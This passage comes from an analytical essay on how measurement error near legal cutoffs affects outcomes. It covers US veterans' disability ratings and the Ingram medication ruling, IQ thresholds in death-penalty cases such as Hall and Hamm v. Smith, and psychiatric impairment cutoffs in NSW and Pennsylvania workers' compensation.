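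The VA also argued that examiners already have to estimate how limited a joint is during a flare-up, which it considered equivalent to the unmedicated state. Bartley pointed out that the two were not the same, because Ingram had flare-ups while taking medication.

On 12 March 2025, the court held that the Board must discount the benefit of medication for muscle, bone and joint conditions when the criteria don't mention it. It sent the case back without finding that Ingram deserved a higher rating. The next rating for a back like his is 40%, for a veteran who can bend forward no more than 30 degrees. Combined with a 10% rating, a 20% rating gives 28%, which rounds to 30%, while a 40% rating gives 46%, which rounds to 50%. For a military retiree with the same ratings, meeting the 50% rule could therefore depend solely on whether impairment is defined with or without medication.

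### The rule of February 2026

The full court declined to rehear the case in May 2025, and the VA appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. On 17 February 2026, while the appeal was pending, the VA also used the power it still had after *Jones* to issue an interim rule, *Evaluative Rating* (2026), which took effect that day, before the public could comment. Under the rule, examiners were not to "estimate or discount" improvements from medication or treatment, whatever the criteria for a condition said. The VA warned that *Ingram* could otherwise affect more than 500 diagnostic codes and force it to decide over 350,000 pending claims again.

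The VA told Task & Purpose (2026) that the rule "simply formalizes" its longstanding practice. That may accurately describe what its examiners did, but the court had been ruling against the practice since 2012.

Two days after publication, Secretary Doug Collins announced on social media that he was halting enforcement. Representative Mark Takano and colleagues objected that the rule was still legally in force (Takano, 2026). Twenty-one members of Congress demanded its withdrawal on 24 February, in a letter published by the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2026). They cited more than 18,000 opposing comments and an estimated saving of $23 billion. If the VA had mostly been rating conditions as treated, much of this saving was presumably new spending that *Ingram* would have required.

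The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) withdrew the rule on 27 February and restored the old text. *Rescission of Interim Final Rule, Evaluative Rating* (2026) explains that many commenters believed the rule could have adverse consequences. The VA did not concede that they were right, and it left the legal questions to the courts.

The Federal Circuit never answered them. Its one-page order in *Ingram v. Collins* (2026) dismissed the appeal on 30 March because both sides had agreed to end it. The earlier *Ingram* decision therefore stands, which NVLSP (2026), the legal organisation that represented Ingram, called a major victory. But no higher court has endorsed its reasoning, and the VA could still propose a similar rule through the normal procedure. A Senate bill, described in *VA Drops Appeal in Key Court Case* by MOAA, an association of military officers, would prevent this by writing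 into law that ratings must discount the effects of medication.

### The case for rating the treated condition

The law compensates veterans for lost earning capacity. The VA argues that if medication allows a veteran to work, the veteran has lost less and should not be paid for "a level of disability they are not actually experiencing". Judge Kasold, one of the two judges who wanted to overturn *Jones*, similarly argued that McCarroll's blood pressure on medication was his actual blood pressure, and that taking pills is part of ordinary life for people with his condition.

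Kasold also questioned the inference from silence. The codes that mention medication mostly use the need for it as a sign of severity, and none requires the Board to work out how much it helps. This is a strong objection to *Jones*, because a code that awards 10% for needing daily medication shows little about how to treat the benefit of medication under other codes.

The practical argument is that an examiner can see how a treated back moves but not how it would move untreated. Kasold feared that doctors would either guess or take patients off their medication to find out, and that taking them off it could be malpractice. The VA weakened this argument by noting in *Ingram* that examiners already estimate flare-ups they don't see. But a veteran can usually describe last month's flare-up, while someone who has taken opioids for ten years may no longer know how the pain would feel without them.

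### The case for discounting the benefit

Suppose two veterans have the same injury, and only one takes a daily painkiller. Under the interim rule, the one who takes it could get a lower rating despite also having to live with its side effects. VFW argued that medication can make a condition more tolerable without really improving it, and that the rule would penalise veterans for complying with treatment. MOAA worried that veterans would skip treatment before an examination. Some veterans cannot safely do that. In a comment that the members of Congress quoted, a soldier wrote that his wife, a disabled veteran, could not survive without her medication. A lower rating would reduce the income of someone like her without changing her treatment.

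The rule did not last long enough for anyone to find out how many veterans would skip treatment. The concern is still reasonable, because the examination is a single occasion and a veteran can often choose whether to take a painkiller that morning.

Under the court's definition, a veteran may be able to get a higher rating by exaggerating, whereas under the VA's they may have to risk their health. After the ruling, *Analysis of Ingram v. Collins* (2025), by the law firm Bergmann & Moore, advised veterans' representatives to help veterans submit statements about their limitations when they are not taking medication. The advice is sensible because an honest statement may be the best evidence available. However, an examiner has little to check the statement against, and the veteran gains by overstating.

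### Why better examiners could not settle the dispute

A veteran who can bend forward 50 degrees with medication and 25 degrees without it has two true scores, one on each side of the 30-degree cutoff.

Suppose examiners measure with a standard error of 5 degrees. An examiner who sees the veteran on medication will almost never record 30 degrees or less, but one who sees the same veteran off medication will do so 84% of the time, so the two will disagree about the rating in about 84% of cases. If better training halves the standard error, they will disagree in 98% of cases. Disagreement rises because one examiner measures the impairment with medication and the other measures it without, and random error now puts both measurements on the same side of 30 degrees less often.

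Training matters again once someone has chosen the definition. If an examiner has to estimate the unmedicated figure from the veteran's account and old records, the standard error might be 10 degrees instead of 5, and the estimate would then fall on the correct side of the cutoff only 69% of the time. So the VA is probably right that the court's definition is harder to apply. The extra errors should count against that definition, but they don't show that the law should compensate veterans for the treated condition.

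Mistakes in applying agreed criteria are a separate problem. *Errors in disability cases for ‘painful scars’ resulted in overpayment* (Barrett, 2026) reports that a watchdog found 17,900 cases with at least one VA error in the year to May 2025. Better training and checking could prevent such mistakes without changing what a rating means.

AI developers can report results both with and without safeguards, but the VA has to assign one percentage. Its blood pressure code offers a possible compromise. The code rates the actual pressure, but guarantees at least 10% to a veteran with a history of high readings who needs continuous medication. Similar minimums for other conditions would spare examiners from guessing how severe a condition would be without medication, and would keep treated veterans from losing their entire rating. Veterans would still have some reason to skip treatment, because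 looking worse at the examination could get them a rating above the minimum.

### Disputes over a single step

Veterans still dispute individual ratings even though the scale moves in steps of only ten points. McCarroll wanted 10% instead of 0, and Jones wanted 30% instead of 10%. Ingram's ratings dated from 2011 and were still undecided when the court sent his case back in 2025. As with the graded Swiss pensions, almost any claimant below the maximum could gain from a higher rating.

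The VA processed 2,524,115 rating claims in fiscal year 2025 by 8 August, according to the White House's *ICYMI* (2025). Audacy's *Board of Veterans Appeals surpasses 92,000 completed appeals ahead of 92nd birthday* (2025) reported that the Board had issued over 92,000 decisions by late July.

Veterans can also file a supplemental claim, which asks the VA to reconsider a decision in light of new evidence. *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, which CCK Law, a firm representing claimants, compiled from VA figures, reports 236,808 supplemental claims in 2020 and 685,669 in 2025. The VA granted 48.2% of them in 2025. The new evidence may not have existed at the time of the original decision, so the grant rate doesn't show how many original decisions were wrong. Most of the growth in claims came after a 2022 law extended benefits for exposure to toxic substances.

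These totals mix disputes about the size of a rating with disputes about whether military service caused the condition, so they don't measure how much litigation the ten-point steps produce. *H.R. 6698*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in December 2025, would require the Board to identify in its annual report what causes delays and remands (cases sent back for another decision). If the Board also separated disputes over definitions from disputes over measurements, the VA could see how many of its repeat examinations could have settled the case.

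## The IQ cutoff in US death penalty cases

In US death penalty cases, a few points on an IQ test can help decide whether a state may execute someone. The courts are applying a legal test of intellectual disability, not assigning benefit ratings, but the cases are relevant because the Supreme Court has ruled directly on what a state must do about measurement error near a cutoff.

### *Atkins* and Florida's line at 70

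In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court held that executing people with intellectual disability violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishments. Justice Stevens wrote that such people are less to blame for their crimes, because they find it harder to reason, learn from mistakes and control impulses. The threat of execution is also less likely to deter them, and they may confess to crimes they did not commit.

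The Court relied on clinical definitions with three parts: significantly subaverage intellectual functioning, significant limits in adaptive skills (everyday abilities such as communication, self-care and work), and onset before age 18. It left the states to work out how to apply the ban. Its footnotes put the IQ cutoff at "approximately 70" in one place and "between 70 and 75" in another. Daryl Atkins himself scored 59 on a standard IQ test given by the defence psychologist, but the state's psychologist, who gave him no IQ test, considered him of "average intelligence, at least".

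IQ tests have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 15, so a score of 70 is about two standard deviations below the mean. Florida's statute used two standard deviations as its cutoff for intellectual disability, and the state's courts applied it strictly. A prisoner who had not scored 70 or below could not present other evidence of disability. Freddie Lee Hall, on death row for a 1978 murder, had taken nine IQ evaluations in 40 years, with scores from 60 to 80. A court excluded the two scores below 70 for evidentiary reasons, and the remaining seven ran from 71 to 80. An earlier court had found substantial evidence that Hall had been intellectually disabled all his life, but Florida's rule made that finding irrelevant.

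### Two objections in *Hall v. Florida*

In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to strike down the Florida rule. Justice Kennedy objected partly because the rule ignored the test's standard error of measurement. A person's score can change with health, practice, the examiner's manner or lucky guesses. Kennedy therefore read a score of 71 as a range, from 68.5 to 73.5 with 68% confidence and from 66 to 76 with 95% confidence.

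Kennedy's other objection was that "intellectual disability is a condition, not a number." This would apply even to a perfect test, because a person with an IQ above 70 can have such severe problems in daily life that they function like someone with a lower IQ.

The Court held that a prisoner whose score falls within the test's margin of error must be able to present further evidence, such as medical histories, school records and testimony about past behaviour and family circumstances. It required Florida to hear Hall's evidence but did not decide whether he was disabled.

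Kennedy's objections correspond to reliability and validity, and repeated testing can improve only reliability. Most of the later disagreement arose because the opinion does not clearly separate the two.

Justice Alito, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the ruling undermined the burden of proof. A state may require a prisoner to show that intellectual disability is more likely than not. He calculated that a prisoner who scores 72 on a test with a standard error of 2 has only about a 17% chance of a true IQ of 70 or below. At a score of 74, the chance is about 2.5%. The arithmetic is right, but the objection is weaker than it looks because the ruling gives such a prisoner a hearing, not an exemption. The prisoner must still prove intellectual disability at that hearing.

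Alito's other arguments are harder to answer. Florida let prisoners submit as many IQ scores as they liked, which is a legitimate way to reduce random error, and all of Hall's scores admitted as evidence were above 70. Alito also objected that the majority let evidence about adaptive skills make up for a failure to prove low intellectual functioning, although *Atkins* had treated the two as separate requirements. Judgements about adaptive skills are largely subjective, so he expected similar prisoners to get different results. He also objected that the majority took its standard from professional associations, which revise their definitions and sometimes reverse the revisions.

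### Which scores count

Three years later, in *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the Court applied *Hall* to a case in which two Texas courts had relied on different test scores. A trial-level court accepted six of Bobby James Moore's scores, which averaged 70.66, and found him disabled. The state's highest criminal court accepted only two, 78 and 74, which average 76. It disregarded the lower part of the error range, partly because Moore had seemed depressed when he scored 74 on death row.

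The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning. The score of 74 had a range of 69 to 79, and the Texas court could not narrow it by pointing to another possible source of error. Because the range reached 70, the court had to consider Moore's adaptive skills. The Texas court again found that Moore was not disabled. In 2019 the Supreme Court reversed that finding too and concluded that he was disabled (Congressional Research Service, *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled*, 2026).

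Leaving out four scores changed Moore's average by more than five points, about as much as the margin of error. Part of the dispute was about which results to compare, as with the conflicting evaluations of Mythos Preview.

### Five scores for Joseph Smith

Neither case settled what a court should do with several valid scores that are all slightly above 70, which was the question in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). Joseph Clifton Smith murdered a man in Alabama in 1997. He had scored 75 and 74 at school and 72 (error range 69 to 75) before his sentencing. He later scored 78 (72 to 83) on a test given by his own expert and 74 (70 to 79) on one given by the state's expert.

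Alabama defines the first part of intellectual disability as "significantly subaverage intellectual functioning (an IQ of 70 or below)", and the prisoner has to prove it. In the Supreme Court, the state argued that a court must combine a prisoner's IQ scores and ask whether together they prove an IQ of 70 or below. It suggested using the median, the average, a composite score, the overlap of the error ranges or the highest score alone, but did not insist on any one of these.

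The federal trial court had acknowledged that the scores placed Smith just above intellectual disability, but it called this a "close case" and did not consider the scores strong enough to end the inquiry. It then heard about his schooling, his family's experience of him and his ability to live independently. One of Smith's experts thought he met the definition of intellectual disability, while the state's expert saw signs of a learning disability. The court found it more likely than not that Smith was intellectually disabled and set aside his death sentence.

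The appeals court agreed in 2023, but the Supreme Court sent the case back because the ruling might have rested entirely on the 69 at the bottom of the range for Smith's lowest score. The appeals court said in November 2024 that it had taken a "holistic approach" to all the scores and the other evidence. The Supreme Court took the case again and heard argument in December 2025.

On 21 May 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed the case as "improvidently granted", meaning that it should not have agreed to hear it. The vote was five to four, according to Oyez, an archive of Supreme Court cases. The ruling for Smith therefore stands, which effectively saves him from execution, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court decision on death row IQ case will spare prisoner's life* (2026). The dismissal leaves states to decide how to treat multiple IQ scores, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *Intellectual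 Disability, Geography, and a Life or Death Decision* (2026) notes. Disability Scoop's *Supreme Court Punts On Deciding How Intellectual Disability Is Defined* (2026) quoted a warning that others could have used a narrower definition to restrict access to disability services.

### What the justices disagreed about

Three of the five justices in the majority gave no reasons. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, wrote in a concurrence that the case was poorly suited to choosing a method. None of the three experts had calculated an average, a median or a composite, and Alabama had not asked the lower courts to require one. No legislature or appeals court appeared to have adopted the state's proposed rule. Sotomayor also thought the trial court's finding was correct, or at least plausible.

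Alito wrote the main dissent. He read *Hall* as allowing a state to reject a claim when the prisoner fails to prove an IQ of 70 or below, provided the court allows for measurement error. He listed three acceptable ways to combine scores: a composite, the median, or an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster. Alito stressed that Smith had to show his IQ *is* 70 or below, whereas the appeals court had found only that it *could be*. Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Gorsuch joined his call for guidance, but not his criticism of the lower courts' analysis of Smith's scores.

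The main question is whether Smith's true IQ or his intellectual functioning has to be 70 or below. If it is his true IQ, Alito is right that Smith's trouble with buying groceries or keeping a bank account is weak evidence of whether that IQ is 69 or 74. If it is his intellectual functioning, an IQ score is one measure among several, and the trial court's approach makes sense. The bracket in Alabama's definition supports Alito's reading. But Alabama had told the trial court that state law allowed other evidence when a person's IQ was above 70.

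Justice Thomas joined Alito but also wanted to overrule *Atkins*. He argued that the ban on cruel and unusual punishments originally covered only methods of punishment, and that the common law spared only people with far more severe disabilities. Overruling *Atkins* would remove the cutoff from constitutional law instead of settling how to measure people near it.

### What combining the scores can do

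The average of Smith's five scores is 74.6. If the errors of *n* tests are independent and each test has the same standard error, then

standard error of the average = standard error of one test ÷ √*n*

With a standard error of 3, the figure for Smith's 72, five tests give 3 ÷ √5, or about 1.3. The formula fails if the errors have a common cause. If the errors on any two tests have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the average is larger by a factor of √(1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ):

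| Correlation between errors | Standard error of the average | 95% range for Smith | Chance of a true IQ of 70 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 72.0 to 77.2 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 70.0 to 79.2 | 2% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 68.7 to 80.5 | 6% |

At a correlation of 1, the tests all make the same error, and five are no better than one.

Practice can produce shared errors, because a person who has taken similar tests before may score higher. In Smith's case the 74 from the state's expert came after the 78, but a strong practice effect would have made the later score higher. Outdated norms can produce shared errors too. Average performance on IQ tests rose by roughly three points a decade in the United States for much of the twentieth century, so a test that compares people with a sample from ten years earlier overstates their scores by about three points. Kennedy pointed out in *Hall* that a flawed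 test, or one that examiners repeatedly give incorrectly, can produce consistent scores that are all wrong.

Errors in the same direction also shift the centre of the range. If each of Smith's scores was 3 points too high, his corrected average is 71.6. The chance that his true IQ is 70 or below is then about 12% if the remaining errors are independent, and 25% if they have a correlation of 0.5. An IQ of 70 or below becomes more likely than not only if the shared error exceeds 4.6 points. Based on the scores alone, Smith probably did not meet the cutoff, so the finding in his favour depends on the other evidence.

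A composite score can give a different answer from an average. Fewer people average 74.6 over five tests than score 74.6 on one, because a person who does badly on one test usually does a little better on another. The composite takes account of this by moving the result further from 100:

composite = 100 − (100 − average) ÷ √((1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *n*)

Here *r* is the correlation between people's scores on different tests, not between the errors. If *r* is 0.9, Smith's composite is 73.5. Its 95% range is 70.8 to 76.3, assuming independent errors and a standard error of 3 on each test. If *r* is 0.8, the composite is 72.3 and the range, on the same assumptions, is 69.4 to 75.2, which includes 70. Under Alito's rule for composites, a court could use the scores to reject Smith's claim if *r* is 0.9 but not if it is 0.8. Sotomayor's caution about choosing a method without expert evidence therefore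 seems justified.

This also explains a confusing exchange between the opinions. Sotomayor cited a professional association's argument that when several scores are close to the cutoff, the true score may be even lower because of regression to the mean. Regression to the mean normally has the opposite effect, since the best estimate of a person's true score is slightly closer to 100 than a single very low score. The association's conclusion still holds for composite scores.

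### Lowest, highest or average

A court could also pick one score. The following figures are for two people, with true IQs of 67 and 73, who each take five tests with independent errors and a standard error of 3:

| Rule | True IQ 67, wrongly placed above 70 | True IQ 73, wrongly placed at 70 or below |
|---|---|---|
| A single test | 16% | 16% |
| Lowest of five | 0.01% | 58% |
| Average of five | 1% | 1% |
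| Highest of five | 58% | 0.01% |

In 2023 the appeals court seemed to use the bottom of the error range around the lowest score. That method would place the person with a true IQ of 73 at 70 or below 97% of the time. Alito was right to call it an unsound way to estimate IQ. He gave the example of a pupil who takes a test every year and scores 80 or higher eleven times and 71 once. The method makes more sense as a rule for deciding who gets a hearing, but it would still give one to almost everyone near the cutoff.

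If the lowest score counts, the defense also has a reason to keep testing. With ten tests instead of five, the chance that the person with a true IQ of 73 scores 70 or below at least once rises from 58% to 82%. If the highest score counted, prosecutors would gain from another test.

Alito came close to defending the use of the highest score. He cited experts who say that tiredness, anxiety or deliberate failure can lower a score, while nothing can make it too high. A prisoner facing execution does have a strong reason to do badly, but practice, outdated test norms and lucky guesses can all raise a score. The argument also conflicts with Alito's other statistical point, that the true score is most likely to be in the middle of an error range, because that point assumes errors go equally in both directions.

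Averaging a defendant's IQ scores is much better than using only the highest or lowest, unless there is a specific reason to distrust one of the tests. A court that suspects poor effort on one test should examine that test and perhaps exclude it.

### Accuracy gained and predictability lost

Under *Hall*, scores from 71 to about 75 work somewhat like a guard band, except that a prisoner in the band gets a hearing rather than the exemption. If IQs follow the normal curve, 2.3% of the population is below 70 and 4.8% is below 75, so raising the limit for a hearing from 70 to 75 roughly doubles the number of people who could get one.

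How much accuracy this adds depends on the hearing. Take a prisoner with a true IQ of 68 who is disabled and another with a true IQ of 73 who is not. Each takes one test with a standard error of 2.5. Suppose that a hearing reaches the right answer 80% of the time:

| | Strict cutoff at 70 | Hearing for scores up to 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled prisoner wrongly eligible for execution | 37% | 20% |
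| Other prisoner wrongly exempt | 2% | 16% |

If hearings were right 95% of the time, the disabled prisoner's risk would be 25% under the strict cutoff and 5% under the wider rule. The other prisoner's chance of a mistaken exemption would be 1% and 4% respectively. Better hearings do little to help disabled prisoners when a strict cutoff denies them a hearing. The wider rule leads to more mistaken exemptions, but there is a strong reason to accept them, because they usually end in life imprisonment, whereas nobody can undo an execution.

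Outcomes do become less predictable, though. Under Florida's old rule, a lawyer could read the test scores and know whether a claim would fail. In Smith's case, the lower courts admitted that the outcome largely depended on which expert the trial judge believed. Alito warned that such cases would become "battles of experts", and that individual judgements would bring back the system *Atkins* had replaced. Sotomayor replied that one of his three methods also relies on an expert's judgement. This is a fair reply about that method, but a composite or a median would leave less room for disagreement once a court had decided which scores were valid.

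There is little evidence on how the change has worked. Smith's lawyers identified 43 cases since *Hall* in which courts evaluated multiple IQ scores. Alito counted 56 by including 13 that the lawyers had listed separately, some of which courts had decided on other grounds. Neither figure shows how many prisoners succeeded. In *Phillips v. Florida* (2021), a draft brief, the disability rights organisation NDRN said it knew of no reported data on how many prisoners had lost because of measurement error in the nine states that may have had strict cutoffs. Moore and Smith both avoided execution after courts looked beyond their scores, but cases that reach the Supreme Court are too unusual to show how often that happens.

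## Workers' compensation: impairment percentages in New South Wales and Pennsylvania

The US Supreme Court required Florida to allow for measurement error near its IQ cutoff. Legislatures have more freedom with injured workers' benefits and can move a cutoff to save money, as the Australian state of New South Wales did in 2026. In Pennsylvania, the cutoff stayed at 50% impairment from 1996 to 2017, but a private medical association twice rewrote the guide that doctors used to calculate impairment.

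### Whole person impairment

Both states rate "whole person impairment", the percentage of the whole body's function that an injury has permanently taken away. Many US states use the American Medical Association's *Guides to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment*, a book of rating tables now in its sixth edition. New South Wales has its own guidelines.

A doctor using the Guides finds an impairment percentage for the injured body part and converts it into a percentage of the whole person. In *Sherri M. Connelly v. Keystone Home Health Service (Workers’ Compensation Appeal Board)*, Judge McCullough (2026) describes a woman with an 8% impairment of the arm. An arm counts as 60% of the whole person, so her whole-person rating was 5%.

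Whole person impairment doesn't measure lost earnings, so a concert pianist and a history teacher who lose the same finger get the same percentage. A Swiss official would instead assess what each could still earn.

### The psychiatric scale

For psychological injuries, the New South Wales guidelines require a psychiatrist to use the Psychiatric Impairment Rating Scale, according to the law firm Turner Freeman. The scale covers self-care, social and recreational activities, travel, relationships, concentration and employability. The psychiatrist puts the worker in one of five classes for each area. The descriptions for two of the areas, and the range of percentages for each class, come from Athanasou (2024), in *A Report on the Ratings of Psychiatrists Using the Psychiatric Impairment Rating Scale*:

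| Class | Impairment | Travel | Employability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–3% | Can go to new places alone | Can do the old job full-time |
| 2 | 4–10% | Can go out alone, but only in familiar areas | Can work full-time elsewhere, or up to 20 hours a week in the old job |
| 3 | 11–30% | Can't leave home without a support person | Can work under 20 hours a week in a less demanding job |
| 4 | 31–60% | Finds leaving home extremely uncomfortable even with a trusted person | Can work under 20 hours a fortnight, with erratic attendance |
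| 5 | 61–100% | May need two or more people to supervise | Can't work at all |

The psychiatrist takes the median of the six classes, rounding a half up, and also adds the six together. A conversion table turns the median and the total into a percentage. With a median of 3, the total can be anything from 13 (classes 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3) to 22 (classes 3, 3, 3, 3, 5 and 5), and the percentage runs from 11 to 30. If the steps between them are even, then

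percentage = 11 + (total − 13) × 19 ÷ 9

which, rounded to whole numbers, gives these results at the upper end:

| Total of the six classes | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impairment | 19% | 22% | 24% | 26% | 28% | 30% |

### A difference of one class

Suppose a psychiatrist puts a worker in class 5 for employability, class 2 for travel and class 3 for everything else. The total is 19 and the rating is 24%. A second psychiatrist agrees on everything except travel, for which they choose class 3 because they think the worker can't walk to the local shops alone. This makes the total 20 and the rating 26%. Since July 2026 the cutoff for long-term weekly payments has been 25%, so the worker's income may depend on which travel class is chosen.

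A change of one class can make a much larger difference when it changes the median. A worker in classes 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 5 has a median of 3 and a rating of 28%. If one of the 3s becomes a 4, the median is 3.5, which rounds up to 4. This moves the worker into the range from 31 to 60%, where a total of 22 gives a rating of about 47%. Lower on the scale, a worker in classes 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 5 has a rating of 9%, which rises to 19% if one of the 2s becomes a 3.

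Little research exists on how often two psychiatrists rate the same patient one class apart. The scale dates from 1999, when the state's motor accidents authority wanted to replace rating systems that had caused dissatisfaction. One of its designers later wrote that there had been "no time to conduct research". Athanasou found 15 patients whom two psychiatrists had rated independently, usually some months apart. The rank correlation was 0.78 for the percentages and 0.85 for the totals.

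Treating those correlations as reliabilities gives a rough standard error of measurement. Percentages in Athanasou's main sample of 55 cases had a standard deviation of 6.3, so their standard error is about 3 points. The standard error for the totals is about 1.1, or roughly one class in one area. With an error of 3 points, a worker whose true rating is 23% would score 25% or more about a quarter of the time.

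This looks much better than the reliability of 0.44 among Swiss psychiatrists, but a rank correlation only shows whether two examiners put patients in the same order. If one psychiatrist rated everybody 5 points higher than the other, the correlation would be 1, but they would still disagree about many workers near a cutoff. Fifteen patients are also too few for a precise estimate.

The scale's validity is in doubt too. Athanasou cites a 2013 study in which psychiatrists judged how disabled a person in each class would be. Their figures were much higher than the scale's, although only 21 of the 135 psychiatrists approached had replied.

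### From 31% to 28%

Before the reform, workers with a psychological injury needed an impairment rating of 21% to keep receiving weekly payments after 260 weeks. The New South Wales government wanted to stop payments after 130 weeks unless their rating was at least 31%. It tried to rush its changes through parliament in May 2025, but parliament sent them to an inquiry, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Significant reforms to the NSW compensation scheme passed*.

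The government's argument was mainly about cost. It said that without reform, premiums for employers with no claims against them would rise by at least 36% over three years, the trade publication insuranceNEWS.com.au reported in *Workers' comp overhaul passes after months of deadlock*. The employers' group Business NSW said one in five of its members expected such an increase to close their business.

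Psychiatrists, unions and lawyers opposed the plan. Stacks Law Firm's *Move to increase psychological injury threshold in NSW workers comp bill defeated* reports that some predicted more suicides and thought the higher cutoff would make a successful claim almost impossible. The firm represents injured workers, but the rating scale supports the concern about claims. Class 4 begins at 31%, so a worker would have needed a median that rounded to 4, which requires a rating of class 4 or 5 in at least three of the six areas. Somebody who could not work at all and had a moderate impairment in the other five areas would have been rated at 26% and lost their payments.

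None of the 55 people in Athanasou's main sample had a rating above 26%, which suggests that ratings of 31% are rare. But the sample was small, and fewer than half of the cases came from work accidents, so it can't show how many workers the plan would have excluded.

Parliament rejected the 31% cutoff. In November 2025 it passed the *Workers Compensation Legislation Amendment Act 2025*, which introduced the 130-week limit but left the cutoff at 21%. The government then accepted a compromise from members outside the two main parties. The resulting *Workers Compensation Legislation Amendment (Reform and Modernisation) Bill 2026* became law in February 2026 and raised the cutoff in three stages.

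### Three kinds of payment, three sets of cutoffs

Workers can receive weekly payments, a lump sum for the impairment itself, and damages if the employer's negligence caused the injury. The two Acts and the state regulator, in SIRA's *Workers Compensation Reform FAQs* (2026), give these cutoffs for psychological injuries, depending on when the worker reports the injury:

| Injury reported | Weekly payments beyond the usual limit | Damages |
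|---|---|---|
| Before July 2026 | 21%, after 260 weeks | 15% |
| From 1 July 2026 | 25%, after 130 weeks | 25% |
| From 1 July 2027 | 27%, after 130 weeks | 27% |
| From 1 July 2029 | 28%, after 130 weeks | 28% |

The lump-sum cutoff for psychological injuries remains 15%. Police officers, paramedics and firefighters are exempt from the new cutoffs.

The largest increase was therefore for damages, although most of the political argument was about weekly payments. A worker with a psychiatric rating of 22% can sue a negligent employer if they reported the injury on 30 June 2026, but not if they reported it a day later. A worker with a physical injury still needs only 15% to sue. The scale's designers meant psychiatric ratings to be broadly comparable with physical ones, but the same percentage now gives workers different rights depending on the type of injury.

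The scale moves in steps of about two percentage points, so the later increases in the cutoff are less gradual than they look. Workers need a total of 20 to meet a cutoff of 25% and a total of 21 to meet a cutoff of 27%. A total of 21 also meets the final cutoff of 28%, so the last increase will not affect most workers.

If a previous condition caused part of a worker's impairment but its share would be hard to determine, the assessor normally deducts a tenth of the rating. In the 2025 Act's example, this reduces a rating of 30% to 27%, so the worker would qualify in 2027 but not in 2029.

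Parliament softened the cutoff for weekly payments, but not the one for damages, by adding an intermediate benefit. Workers rated from 21% up to the main cutoff can receive another 52 weeks of payments, at up to 60% of their earlier pay. They must either have no capacity for work, or work at least 15 hours a week and earn at least $225. For someone who earned $1,500 a week and can't work at all, the extra year is worth up to $46,800. A rating of 26% instead of 24% can extend payments beyond that year.

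The government's cost argument is a legitimate reason to spend less, since employers pay for the scheme. But premiums don't affect whether a person rated at 24% can work, and neither the injuries nor the rating scale changed on 1 July 2026. Parliament at least moved the cutoff by a public vote, whereas Anthropic revised its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. Under the 2026 Act, ministers can lower the cutoffs by regulation, but only parliament can raise them.

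Parliament also ordered a review of the psychiatric scale, including its reliability and possible replacements. The final report is due by August 2027, a month after the cutoff rises to 27%. It would have made more sense to measure the scale's error before raising the cutoffs by a few points.

### One assessment for everything

Since July 2026, most workers have been entitled to only one impairment assessment for each incident. The same rating determines their weekly payments, medical expenses, lump sum and damages. SIRA allows a second assessment only if the worker's condition has worsened unexpectedly and the rating would rise by at least 10 points.

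From mid-2027 SIRA will choose the assessor, which should stop workers and insurers from looking for a favourable psychiatrist. But with a single assessment, random error can't be averaged out. If one rating has a standard error of 3 points, the average of two independent ratings would have a standard error of about 2.1. A worker rated at 24% whose true score is 27% can't ask for another assessment on the ground that the first was probably too low.

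The worker can still dispute the rating before the state's Personal Injury Commission, where a medical assessor examines the case. Either side can appeal the assessor's decision, but only on limited grounds. In a 2019 case before its predecessor, the Workers Compensation Commission, the appeal panel reviewed only the two grounds raised, that the assessor had used incorrect criteria and had made a demonstrable error. A psychiatrist who chooses class 2 where most colleagues would choose class 3 may not have used incorrect criteria or made a demonstrable error, so the share of ratings that panels overturn would understate how often psychiatrists disagree.

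Appeals also involve how ratings should account for treatment, the question that divided the US Department of Veterans Affairs and its court. Assessors in New South Wales can adjust a rating for the effects of treatment, and a judge ruling on one such adjustment stressed that they should explain why they did or didn't make one, according to Mondaq's *Psychiatric permanent impairment adjustment for the effects of treatment Zoric decision*. A one-point adjustment can decide a claim when the rating is near a cutoff.

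### *Protz* and the newest edition

Mary Ann Protz injured her right knee in a fall at work in Pennsylvania in 2007. After 104 weeks of total disability benefits, an injured worker in the state had to undergo an impairment rating. A worker rated at 50% or higher still counted as totally disabled, while one rated lower counted as partially disabled. Partial disability payments started at the same weekly amount but could last no more than 500 weeks, or about nine and a half years.

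A doctor rated Protz at 10%, far from the cutoff. She challenged the guide the doctor had used. The law required doctors to use "the most recent edition" of the Guides, which was the fourth when the legislature passed the law in 1996 and the sixth when the doctor examined Protz in 2011. Judge Pellegrini (2015), in *Mary Ann Protz v. Workers’ Compensation Appeal Board (Derry Area School District)*, noted that each edition can change the rating for the same injury.

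The association published the sixth edition in January 2008, and the state agency let doctors use the fifth until the end of August so that they had time to take a training course. In 2010 a Pennsylvania court ruled that this grace period was illegal because the law required the newest edition. In principle, a worker's right to benefits could therefore change on the day a private association published a new edition, before doctors had learned to use it.

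Pellegrini's court held that the legislature had unconstitutionally given away its power to make law, and ordered a new rating under the fourth edition. In June 2017 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down the whole rating procedure. WorkComp Writer's *Pennsylvania High Court Strikes Down Use of “Most Recent” AMA Guides* (2017) quotes Justice Wecht's reasoning that the association could write a formula that put virtually every claimant above 50%, or almost none. It could also publish a new edition every ten years or every ten weeks. It had no duty to hold public hearings, and voters could not remove the doctors who wrote the Guides.

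In *Protz, M., Aplt. v. WCAB (Derry Area SD)*, Chief Justice Saylor (2017) agreed with the result but objected to writing future medical texts into law without some continuing public review. He saw no need to suppose that the association would act in bad faith, which makes his argument the stronger one. Doctors might revise a table for good medical reasons and still take away somebody's benefits.

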